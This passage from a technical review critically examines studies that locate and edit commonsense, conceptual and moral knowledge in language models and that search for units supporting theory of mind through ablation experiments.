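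Ordinary causal tracing measures the probability of a short answer. For longer answers, the researchers damaged the first part of the prompt, restored one internal state, and let the model write a completion. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B then rated how similar the completion was to the target, and the researchers used the average of their ratings instead of a probability. This makes tracing possible for whole phrases but adds a source of error. For example, a completion saying that someone about to get married wants to book a honeymoon would be sensible, but it would receive a low rating because it differs from the target.

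The researchers traced 100 items for each relation and recorded the three highest-scoring layers for each item. The recorded MLP layers were mostly in the early and middle parts of the model, while the attention layers were scattered over most of its depth. The researchers concluded that common sense is dispersed across both MLP and attention layers. However, if the scores are noisy, the top three layers will vary from item to item even when the model uses the same layers every time, so scatter alone is weak evidence of dispersed storage.

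In a second experiment, they compared the hidden states before and after each layer. They first assumed that a similarity near zero means a layer contributes a great deal, but when they interpreted the results, they wrote that it means the layer is "not very helpful for the final prediction". For everyday statements, the similarity was near zero only in the early and middle MLP layers, and for facts it was near zero everywhere except the middle ones. Neither reading supports both of the results they describe. The first fits their conclusion about common sense, but it implies that the middle MLP layers matter least for facts, contrary to most tracing results. The second fits the facts but would place common sense in the late layers.

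### What the attention edits contribute

Their editing method, DEM (Dynamics-aware Editing Method), uses the first reading. For each statement, it picks the three layers with similarities closest to zero and uses MEMIT's formula to change both the MLP and attention weights in those layers. They compared it with PMET, an earlier locate-then-edit method that changes layers 3–8 of GPT-J for every statement. GPT-4 judged whether the edited model's answers matched the target answers.

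In GPT-J, DEM improved efficacy from 56.8 to 60.3 and generalization from 53.3 to 57.4. The largest gain was on a separate "commonsense" score, from 27.9 to 41.7, which seems to measure whether an edit about "PersonX" still works with an ordinary name. The gains in LLaMA-2 7B were similar, with a rise from 27.7 to 43.4 on the commonsense score. Even so, about 40% of the edits failed on their own prompts. The researchers also removed parts of DEM one at a time in GPT-J:

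| Version | Efficacy | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| Full DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| Without attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Without MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| Without choosing layers for each statement | 57.6 | 31.5 |

Efficacy falls by 1.8 points without the attention edits and by 41.5 points without the MLP edits. With attention edits alone, the model does only about four points better than with no edit. The researchers nevertheless call the attention layers crucial for editing common sense. If the attention weights held much of this knowledge and DEM could edit it there, the attention edits should have achieved more. Attention layers may store some of it in a form that MEMIT's formula, which was designed for MLP layers, cannot change. The ablation cannot rule this out, but it does not support the claim that attention layers store this knowledge.

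Choosing layers separately for each statement made more difference, particularly to the commonsense score. This could mean that different statements depend on different layers, but confirming it would also require showing that the chosen layers work better than the same number picked at random.

### Where the two studies agree on location

Both studies point to early MLP layers, and both change the model's answers by editing MLP weights. However, Gupta and colleagues report that commonsense knowledge is strongly localized, while *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* describes it as stored throughout the model, including the attention layers.

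This disagreement comes partly from the studies' different methods of measurement. Gupta and colleagues averaged the change in one word's probability over many statements, which emphasizes what the statements have in common. The free-text study scored whole phrases and selected layers for each item, so differences between items were easier to see. The tasks also differ, since judging a statement "True" or "False" might use a small set of layers that fine-tuning had prepared for the task, whereas writing "live happily ever after" draws on knowledge about weddings, people's wishes and a set phrase. Even Gupta and colleagues did not find a single location, because the peak was at layer 5 for verbs and layer 12 for objects.

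Research on scientific rules also suggests that location varies with the task. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 rules of mathematics and physics in three forms: a formula, a description in words and a numerical example. One edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a+b), so that the answer for 16 and 9 becomes 5. In GPT-J, tracing peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions but in layers 13–15 for numerical examples. Formulas and descriptions also peaked in earlier layers than numerical examples in two Qwen models and Llama 3 8B.

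Their editor therefore makes one change in the early layers and another in the middle layers. Averaged over the four models, its accuracy in applying the edited rules to numerical examples was 13.91 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's, and its consistency between the three forms was 50.19 points higher. This advantage may come mainly from inserting all three forms of a rule into the same model rather than from the choice of layers, because the other methods edited each form separately. A better test would insert all three forms with each method and vary only the layers. The middle layers may also be responding to numerical examples because they do arithmetic, whatever rule the example illustrates.

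### Household objects and broader edits

Later editing methods have high reported scores on simpler everyday statements. For *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to invent 900 unusual facts about household objects, such as someone keeping a butter knife in the garage to tighten screws. They inserted 50 of these facts one after another into Llama 3.2 3B and tested it with five-option multiple-choice questions. AlphaEdit scored 0.93 on the edited facts and 0.90 on questions that required applying them, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for MEMIT. MEMIT_CSK scored 0.87 and 0.84, but it was tested in the much older GPT-2 XL, so its result is weak evidence about the method.

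These edits resemble ordinary fact triples because each has one subject and one new answer, but they leave an ambiguity that facts about location usually don't have. A butter knife in the garage can still spread butter, but the test accepts only "tightening screws". The unedited model scored 0.00 on every measure, including locality, which is supposed to test whether unrelated answers stay the same. Random guessing among five options would score about 0.20, so it is unclear what the locality score measures.

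In *ConKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make edits about "soil" also apply to "dirt". Their method first rewrites a statement in more general terms and then generates new examples from the general version. As an illustration, "Soil absorbs oil" might become "Porous material absorbs liquid", which could then yield "A sponge absorbs milk". The researchers generated about 160,000 statements this way with GPT-4o and used them to edit four models with ROME, MEMIT or GRACE, an editor with an external memory.

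The edited models completed everyday statements more plausibly, and the best of them improved on five question-answering benchmarks, including one on physical and one on social situations. With MEMIT, the broader edits worked better than edits without the generalization step. However, VERA, the program that had identified the implausible statements, also graded the results. Two human experts confirmed the trend, but they saw only completions that VERA had already accepted. Because it uses so many statements, the method also resembles training on a new dataset more than changing one belief. The improvement does not show that any model now has a single, editable rule about porous materials.

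In both *ConKE* and Gupta and colleagues' study, the edits correct mistakes, so they agree with most of what the model learned in training. Making a model believe that soil repels oil would be a harder test. Slocum and colleagues found that even training on many synthetic documents produced brittle beliefs when the claims contradicted basic world knowledge.

Longer passages cause further difficulties. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes editing with new knowledge given as free text, without a labelled subject, relation or object. According to *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), a model edited with a passage containing several pieces of knowledge recalls the later ones less accurately. This is probably because the model learns each sentence as a continuation of the sentences before it, which are missing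 when someone asks about that sentence alone. Test collections for this kind of editing, such as the 1,000 invented texts in UnKEBench that *AnyEdit* (2025) uses, consist largely of factual passages, so they do not measure how well it works for common sense.

### Moral judgements

People agree even less about moral judgements than about other social knowledge. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote moral judgements in a form that ROME can edit, with an action as the subject. For example, one edit changes what "Cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". The main test contains 1,200 specific actions, 300 for each of four ethical theories. The table shows average success in GPT-2 XL, where 1 is perfect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

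| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb phrase reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's better results could mean that models encode moral reasoning in a more distributed way than facts. The difference between ROME's scores suggests a simpler explanation, which they also mention. ROME's key comes from the action, so the edit usually still works with a new verb phrase but fails when the action is described as "bending the rules during an exam". MEMIT_CSK had the same problem with "soil" and "dirt". ROME did much better with the aliases of named people in Cohen and colleagues' tests. An early layer may produce similar keys for two names of one person but quite different keys for two descriptions of an action.

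Many of the edits also replace one description with another when both could be true. Keeping a promise might show both reliability and "self-rigidity", and funding wildlife conservation might protect both biodiversity and tourism. An edit may therefore change which word the model predicts without changing its moral judgement.

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited models' moral judgements of actions and their choices between actions. Their benchmark contains 1,001 scenarios, from everyday manners to difficult dilemmas. ROME and fine-tuning could push open models towards either the ethical or the unethical answer in a given scenario. A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on other moral questions, including some from other datasets. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most easily, while those about duties were more stable.

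Such a broad effect would count as poor specificity in fact editing. Huang and colleagues interpret it as a shift in the model's overall moral alignment. That is possible, but an edit could also disturb how the model answers questions in a particular format. The datasets have equal numbers of right and wrong actions, so a model that gave every action the same verdict would score about 50%. A drop to that level would therefore look like a loss of moral judgement. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the edited model also gives more wrong answers to non-moral questions in the same format.

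In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) constructed a case in which an edit passes a moral test without changing the intended priority. Ji gave twelve small networks descriptions of two workshops, one that a group had promised to run and one that would help more people. The networks answered three questions: which workshop to choose, which one keeps the promise, and which one helps more people. Before the edit, they always chose the promised workshop. Ji then replaced the weights that signal the first question with a copy of those that signal the third. After the edit, the networks chose the workshop that helps more people in every conflict and still answered both factual questions correctly.

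When asked what to choose, the edited networks only answered "Which helps more people?", which made them appear to favor benefits over promises. Ji showed this by scoring the same answers against a more demanding target, in which a promise should still win if the other workshop would help only one or two more people. The unedited networks gave the promise-keeping answer in all of these cases, while the edited networks never did.

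A second model had a separate weight for promises. It scored each workshop by the number of people helped, plus about 12 for an ordinary promise, and chose the one with the higher score. When Ji reduced the weight from about 12 to 2.5, the model switched to the larger workshop in all cases with a difference of three to six people. When the difference was one or two, it still kept 91.7% of promises, the same as before the edit. The edit changed the tradeoff itself, but this was possible because Ji had designed the model with a weight that controls it. Nobody has found a comparable weight for promises in an ordinary language model.

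## Editing the definition of a concept

If a model's definition of "publisher" is wrong, correcting its answers one company at a time could take thousands of edits. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) instead replaced the definition of a concept and tested whether this changed how the model classified the concept's instances.

The paper's dataset, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from DBpedia, a database that arranges things in a hierarchy of classes. Each edit gives one concept the definition of another. For example, "military person" can take the definition of "jockey", which belongs to the same broad class in DBpedia, or that of "settlement", which belongs to a different one. The concepts are mostly concrete kinds of things, with very few abstract ones such as rules and emotions, so the dataset offers little direct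 evidence about "left" or "help".

### From definition to instance

To see what such an edit should do, suppose that "publisher" takes the definition of "skyscraper". One of the publishers in the dataset is Victoria University Press. A model that had really changed the concept would answer as follows:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the definition of "publisher"? | a company that prints and distributes books or other media | a very tall building |
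| Is Victoria University Press a publisher? | yes | no |
| Is the Empire State Building a publisher? | no | yes |
| Is a publisher a kind of building? | no | yes |
| Can a publisher turn down a novel? | yes | no |
| Does Victoria University Press bring out books? | yes | yes |

The last answer stays the same because the edit changes what "publisher" means, not what the company does. ConceptEdit covers only the first two rows. For the second, Wang and colleagues ask whether an instance t belongs to concept C before and after the edit, and define

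Instance Change = I_before(t ∈ C) − I_after(t ∈ C)

where I is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. An instance that leaves the class scores 1, and one that stays scores 0. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/452, which suggests that the researchers tested one instance per concept.

The other new measure, Concept Consistency, evaluates the definition that the edited model generates. GPT-4 scores the definition 1 if it is closer to the new definition, −1 if it is closer to the old one, and 0 if it resembles neither. GPT-4 and a human judge disagreed on only three of 50 definitions.

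### Reciting a definition without applying it

The researchers edited four models, resetting each model after every edit. The table shows results for definitions from the same broad class. In each cell, the first number is efficacy on the definition and the second is Instance Change, both in percent. They measured efficacy with the lenient token-by-token method.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
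|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 69.2 / 17.7 | 100.0 / 19.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| ROME | 86.5 / 23.0 | 99.2 / 14.2 | 92.5 / 32.7 | 96.5 / 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 51.1 / 3.3 | 99.8 / 13.1 | 91.2 / 30.8 | 95.2 / 16.8 |
| New definition in the prompt | 88.3 / 4.4 | 88.4 / −18.1 | 89.2 / 3.8 | 90.2 / 0.4 |

At best, about a third of the instances left their old class. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 produced the sharpest contrast. In 366 of 452 cases the model wrote a definition closer to the new one, more than with any other method, but it reclassified almost none of the instances. It had learned to recite the definition without using it to classify anything. (The negative score for GPT-J arises because the model failed to recognise some instances before the edit and accepted them afterwards.)

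The prompting results make the low scores harder to interpret. With the new definition in the prompt, LLaMA-2 still left nearly every instance in its old class. In Cohen and colleagues' tests with facts, prompting had worked better than ROME, but here it worked much worse. The models might be poor at applying a strange definition, or they might take "publisher" in its usual sense when asked about a real company. The question also follows two solved examples, and in one of them the answer is that the company FrancoAngeli is a publisher. This contradicts the new definition when the edited concept is "publisher". Low Instance Change therefore doesn't always mean that an edit failed to change the right weights.

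### Which instances join the class

An edited model should also accept instances that fit the new definition. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds this test for the same 452 concepts. In one example, the edit redefines "island" as "athlete who plays American football", so the model should accept the player Adam Bisnowaty as an island and reject Liard Island.

The next table rearranges their results for definitions from a different broad class. It shows the percentage of old and new instances that each model placed in the class after the edit. A complete change would give 0% for old instances and 100% for new ones.

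| Model and method | Old instances accepted | New instances accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 59.5 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, prompt | 93.8 | 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt | 99.8 | 92.5 |

After ROME edits, LLaMA-2 still accepted old instances more than four times as often as new ones. GPT-2 XL accepted most of both, so it may have tended to answer yes whatever the instance. Mistral accepted 92.5% of new instances, but with the same prompts it also accepted nearly all the old ones. No weight-editing method raised the acceptance rate for new instances more than 2.4 percentage points above the rate for old ones in any of the four models.

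Niu and colleagues also propose MICE, which stores the new definitions outside the model and retrieves them to add to the prompt when a question involves an edited concept. It scored best on many of their measures, but its largest lead for new instances over old ones was only about 15 points.

Some of their other questions depend on DBpedia's peculiar hierarchy, which places American football players under "species". After the edit to "island", the expected answer is therefore that an island belongs to the superclass "species". A person who fully accepted the new definition might well disagree.

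### Concept edits in sequence

ROME's problems with long sequences of edits appear sooner with concepts than with facts. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied up to 200 ConceptEdit edits to LLaMA-2 7B. They also tested PRUNE, a method that limits the damage to the edited matrix. PRUNE is based on the matrix's condition number,

κ = σ_max / σ_min

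where σ_max and σ_min are its largest and smallest singular values. A larger κ allows a new edit to disturb old associations more. As edits accumulate, σ_max grows while σ_min hardly changes, so PRUNE shrinks the largest singular values of the summed updates.

| Edits | ROME: efficacy | ROME: Instance Change | ROME: inference task | With PRUNE: efficacy | With PRUNE: Instance Change | With PRUNE: inference task |
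|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 75.7 | 25.0 | 63.5 |
| 50 | 55.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 56.5 | 8.0 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 20.0 | 53.2 |
| 200 | 10.1 | −9.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 46.2 |

In the inference task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero means the model had almost stopped giving usable answers. This happened after 50 concept edits, whereas general abilities had stayed fairly stable for about 50 fact edits with ROME. Most instances remained in their old class throughout. PRUNE slowed the decline, but Instance Change rose to 32% at 200 edits while efficacy was still falling. Instances may therefore have left the class because the model was answering "no" more often rather than because it was applying the new definitions.

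Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is more abstract and harder to edit than facts. Answer length could also explain part of the difference in difficulty, since definitions in ConceptEdit average 13 tokens, while most answers in zsRE have fewer than ten. Comparing definitions with equally long factual descriptions would separate the effect of abstractness from that of length.

More recent editors cope with much longer sequences. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply the weight matrix W by a matrix R instead of adding an update to it. They choose R to minimize

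λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖² subject to RᵀR = I

where K₀ holds the keys to preserve, and K₁ and V₁ the new keys and values. The constraint makes R a rotation or reflection, so it leaves all the singular values of W, and therefore κ, unchanged.

After 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this method, MOSE, had 98.9% efficacy on CounterFact. On ConceptEdit, it had 97.0% when the new definition came from the same broad class and 78.6% when it came from a different one. On the same three tests, AlphaEdit scored 90.2%, 81.5% and 70.1%, and ROME and MEMIT scored zero. Much of the gap between facts and concepts seems to depend on how far the new definition is from the old one. But the comparison with facts is inexact, because ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts and a run of 4,000 edits must either reuse concepts or include additional edits. Xu and colleagues do not report Instance Change, so their results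 show that a model can retain many new definitions, but not whether it applies them.

### Whether a model holds a concept as a definition

People use the word "publisher" correctly without knowing a dictionary definition. A language model learns the word from many sentences about books, authors and contracts, and the definition is only one more sentence containing it. To edit the definition, ROME searches for a new value that makes the model more likely to continue "The definition of publisher is" with the new text. The search does not require the model to change how it classifies Victoria University Press, so an edit could fail to reclassify the company even if some other change to the weights would succeed.

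There is some evidence that models rely on more than definitions. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found that both taxonomy and similarity affect how models extend a new property from a category, such as birds, to a member, such as sparrows. If classification also depends on similarity, a model might keep Victoria University Press in the class after an edit to the definition because it would still resemble other publishing companies.

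Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism by applying causal tracing to the concept "publisher" in LLaMA-2. For prompts of the form "[instance] is a type of", they found the familiar pattern, in which early MLP layers matter first and attention matters later. For the definition, early MLP and attention layers both mattered. When the prompt contained both the instance and the concept, the strongest attention effects came from the first ten layers. This may help explain why edits to MLP layers change the definition more easily than the classification. But the analysis covers little more than one concept, though results for "school" were similar, and the traced layers are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

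Editing an instance produces more of the expected changes than editing a class name. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) moved familiar things into new categories in LLaMA-2 7B, such as by making a cobra a dog. They asked multiple-choice questions about properties that should change, such as whether a cobra barks. The model chose the right new property 43% of the time after ROME edits and 47% when the prompt gave the new category, compared with 14% before editing. Random answers would score about 25%, and people asked to imagine the same changes scored 86%.

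ROME thus transferred some properties that the edit did not mention. The model might have inferred them from the new category, or the edit might have made "cobra" resemble "dog" enough to favour words associated with dogs. In either case, the edit changed which animals counted as dogs without changing the concept of a dog.

How general a concept is may also affect how easily it can be edited. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) used MEND to edit several subject hierarchies at three levels and reports that the most specific items were generally the easiest to edit. In biology, with 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 40.5% for the most specific items and 20.3% for those at the top of the hierarchy. In ConceptEdit, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found only a small difference between concepts at the lowest and middle levels.

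*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes between installing a description, using it in judgements and revising related knowledge. The editing methods in ConceptEdit usually install the new description, but the model usually doesn't use it in judgements. This is a limitation of the methods, because a changed concept should affect classification however the model represents it. It does not show that concepts are impossible to edit.

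### Changing a concept by adding statements

If a model's concept consists of many associations, an editor might have to change many of them. Niu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by adding three or five edits about particular instances to each new definition. With MEMIT, this improved scores for both old and new instances, especially when the two definitions came from different broad classes. Adding more edits slightly reduced performance on questions about how concepts relate to each other.

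ConKE, the method that broadened "Soil absorbs oil" into statements about other materials and liquids, works on a much larger scale. It prompts the model for the consequence of an event and marks the answer for editing if VERA scores its plausibility below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For instance, a correction might be that someone whose neighbour mends their fence feels grateful. ConKE could generalize this to "people feel grateful for a favour", then add the example of someone who borrows a colleague's umbrella.

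Zhang and colleagues found that MEMIT and GRACE gave the most plausible completions overall. On the question-answering benchmarks, the best edited model gained most on SocialIQA, which covers social situations, and on a test of choosing the best explanation for events. (The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' conference paper calls the method ConceptEdit, but it is unrelated to the dataset of that name.)

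GRACE succeeds without changing the original weights, so a large collection of statements can make a model's answers more plausible without changing how its weights represent gratitude or favours. MEMIT changes the weights, but its edits could also work as a collection of separate associations. Comparing results with and without the generalization step does not settle whether they do, because the version with generalization also uses many more statements.

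A better test would compare two equally large sets of edits, one with the general statements and one without, and leave one kind of favour, such as lending things, out of both. If the general statements improved the model's answers about lending more than the same number of particular examples did, this would be evidence that the edits had changed something shared by different favours.

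## Looking for units that serve social reasoning

Theory of mind is an ability, so there is no single statement to correct. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts of a model that this ability depends on, often using a method borrowed from brain imaging.

### The localizer

Neuroscientists look for brain regions involved in reasoning about other people's thoughts by scanning volunteers while they read two kinds of story. In a false-belief story, someone moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the question is where Tom will look for them. In a false-photograph story, a photograph, map or sign is out of date. For example, a bus now leaves an hour later than the old printed timetable shows, and the question is what time the timetable shows. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep outdated facts separate from current ones, but only the false-belief story involves a mind. Regions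 that respond more to false-belief stories are therefore candidates for theory of mind. A pair of contrasting story sets like this is called a *localizer*.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied localizers to language models. They treated each entry of the hidden state after each layer as one unit, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, has 131,072 units. For theory of mind, they used ten stories of each kind from a brain-imaging study and averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens of a story. They then ranked the units with Welch's t-test:

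t = (m_belief − m_photo) / √(s²_belief/10 + s²_photo/10)

Here m is a unit's mean activation over the ten stories of one kind, and s² is its variance. If a unit averaged 0.8 on false-belief stories and 0.5 on false-photograph stories, with a variance of 0.09 in both, t would be 0.3/0.134, or about 2.2. The researchers set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random units.

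The comparison is essential because any ranking has a top 1%, even if no unit is related to beliefs. If all 131,072 units varied at random, about 1,300 would still pass a one-sided test at the 1% level.

The method worked well for language itself. AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units by contrasting sentences with strings of non-words. Ablating the selected units, just 0.125% of the total, clearly reduced scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating random units had little effect. After they ablated 1%, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" mostly with repetitions of "fool".

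The results for theory of mind were much weaker. The researchers tested ten instruction-tuned models on ToMi, a set of short generated stories in which someone moves an object from one container to another. Ablating the selected units hurt performance more than ablating random ones in only four of the ten models. Mistral 7B was one of the four, while Phi-3.5-mini showed no difference. Even in those four, the result satisfies only the test of removal. ToMi was the only theory-of-mind benchmark, so the experiment does not show whether the units matter for other kinds of story, or whether removing them would leave unrelated abilities intact.

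### Units that should not have mattered

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more models and stricter controls. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion weights. The vision-language models took only the mathematical tests with images, so the theory-of-mind results come from the 11 language models. These answered false-belief questions from ToMi, OpenToM (which has longer stories) and FanToM (conversations that characters join and leave).

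Across the benchmarks, ablating the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating the controls, which were random units and the lowest-ranked 1% of units. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than ablating the top-ranked ones.

The paper describes the bottom units as the least activated, which makes this result look stranger than it is. The t-value is negative when a unit responds more to the control texts, and the bottom units have the most negative values. The mathematics localizer contrasts hard sums with easy ones, so its bottom units are those that respond most strongly to easy sums relative to hard ones. It would not be surprising if these units were necessary for mathematics.

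The test of selectivity is more damaging. Jamaa and colleagues also ablated the units from the mathematics localizer, which uses three-digit addition. This lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the units from the theory-of-mind localizer, which uses false-belief stories, so the label "theory-of-mind units" is hard to defend.

Some of the damage may have been only to the models' ability to answer in the required form. Jamaa and colleagues had the models write the letter of the right option, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The mathematics localizer also used 100 texts of each kind instead of ten, which should make its ranking less noisy.

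### Four localizers in twenty models

Ten stories of each kind may simply be too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 1,400 new texts modelled on material from brain-imaging studies, 100 for each of 14 conditions. These form four suites:

| Suite | Example of a target question | Example of a control question |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | Where will Tom look for the keys that Mia has moved? | When does the bus leave according to the old timetable? |
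| GameBeliefs | Why does Ben think Nora offered him only 1 euro? | How much money will Ben have after refusing? |
| CommunicativeIntent | Is Luca being ironic when he says "Great, we'll be early" in a traffic jam? | Does Elena mean it literally when she burns the toast and offers to make more? |
| MoralIntent | Was it permissible for Anna to urge a friend onto a ledge she believed unsafe? | Was it a good idea for Anna to step onto the ledge? |

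The researchers wanted to know whether theory of mind relies on some of the same units as pragmatics, the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. They recorded activations at the last token before the answer and selected up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models. Besides a localizer for each of the four suites, they used one that pooled all the texts and three stricter ones, in which a unit had to distinguish every target condition from every control condition. For the single suites, units chosen on 90% of the texts usually also distinguished target from control texts in the remaining 10%, so their selection was not just due to chance.

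They then ablated the selected units and, as a control, the same number of units with t-values near zero. Each model answered questions from 19–24 datasets on which it had scored above chance, including EWoK's items on social interactions and agent properties. The table shows the estimated losses on theory of mind as regression coefficients, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the coefficients are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such regressions, a loss of 0.25 would take a model from 70% to about 65% correct.

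| Localizer | Loss on theory of mind | Loss beyond that of control units |
|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| Average of all eight localizers | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

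On average, the selected units therefore only just pass the ablation test. Ablating them caused a total loss of 0.25, which is 0.06 more than the loss of about 0.19 from ablating the control units. Most of the damage would thus have occurred with units that did not distinguish the texts. The whole excess comes from the suites on beliefs in ordinary stories and in games. In the other two suites, ablating the selected units did no more damage than ablating the controls.

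Losses on pragmatics were similar, at 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39), which was 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) more than in the control. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that models use some of the same units for both abilities.

To test selectivity, they measured the loss on two general language benchmarks, one of grammar and one of inferences between sentences. The loss was 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35), an interval that includes both zero and losses larger than the average loss on theory of mind. The direct comparison between pragmatics and language was inconclusive too, at 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41). Language scores did fall for GameBeliefs, the suite with the strongest effect, by 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64).

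GameBeliefs also has a possible confound. Its target and control texts tell the same story and differ only in the question. In the published example, the target answers are descriptions ("Nora is trying to cheat him") and the control answers are sums of money. Since the researchers recorded activations just before the answer, some of the selected units might distinguish only whether a description or a number comes next.

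The results on generality are more encouraging, because the losses appear across many datasets and four model families and do not vary noticeably with model size.

### The confound with entity tracking

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of what is where. The task involves no people. A text lists the contents of several boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence about one of them. For most localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, ablating the selected units harmed entity tracking more than anything else the researchers tested. The effect on analogies was smaller or followed a different pattern, so the ablations did not damage all reasoning equally.

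A loss in entity tracking could explain much of the loss in theory of mind. To predict that Tom will look in the bowl, the model has to keep track of the fact that his keys were in the bowl and that Mia moved them to the drawer. If it loses track of the keys, it will answer wrongly even if it could otherwise work out Tom's belief. The units might therefore help with beliefs only because they help track where things are in any text.

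Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics rely on shared entity tracking in addition to social reasoning. This is possible, but the ablations do not isolate social reasoning. One test would be to ask the model three questions about the same story: where the keys are now, where they are in a photograph taken before Mia moved them, and where Tom will look. If an ablation made the model answer only the question about Tom incorrectly, entity tracking alone could not explain the effect.

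### A few sensitive weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched the weights instead of the activations. They report that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights can substantially reduce its theory-of-mind scores. To choose the weights, they estimated how much the loss on false-belief stories and their controls depends on each one:

F_i = average of (∂ℓ/∂w_i)²

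Here ℓ is the loss at the final token of a story, w_i is a single weight, and F_i is a diagonal entry of the *Fisher information matrix*. When F_i is large, a small change to w_i has a large effect on the loss. The researchers marked the most sensitive weights in each weight matrix, left out those that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text, and replaced the remaining marked weights with the average of the unmarked weights. Random changes of the same size had virtually no effect.

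In some of the test stories, James leaves his keys in a drawer and Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is out. In one control version, Linda phones to tell him, so he should look in the cabinet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change. The average covers all eight kinds of story tested.

| Model | All stories | James doesn't know | Linda tells James |
|---|---|---|---|
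| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 48.0 → 20.0 | 73.0 → 50.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.8 → 51.7 | 68.0 → 64.0 | 47.0 → 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 70.0 → 55.0 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 77.5 → 78.5 |

Removing the weights impairs social reasoning in most models. The reported effect is probably too large, because Wu and colleagues tried removing 25 different numbers of weights and reported whichever caused the largest drop in performance for each model.

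The losses do not look like damage to a specific ability to represent false beliefs, which should lower accuracy most when a character is mistaken. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy hardly fell when James didn't know about the move, but it halved when Linda had told him about it. In another set of stories, about a bag with a misleading label, the same model's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 87.5% to 96.0%.

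The results on selectivity are even worse. After the change, most models were also less able to repeat a text word for word, especially a long one, and scored lower on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers had tried to preserve language ability by sparing weights that matter for web text, and most models did predict ordinary text almost as well as before. But predicting web text rarely requires finding one exact word far back in the prompt, so this precaution would not protect weights that help with such lookups.

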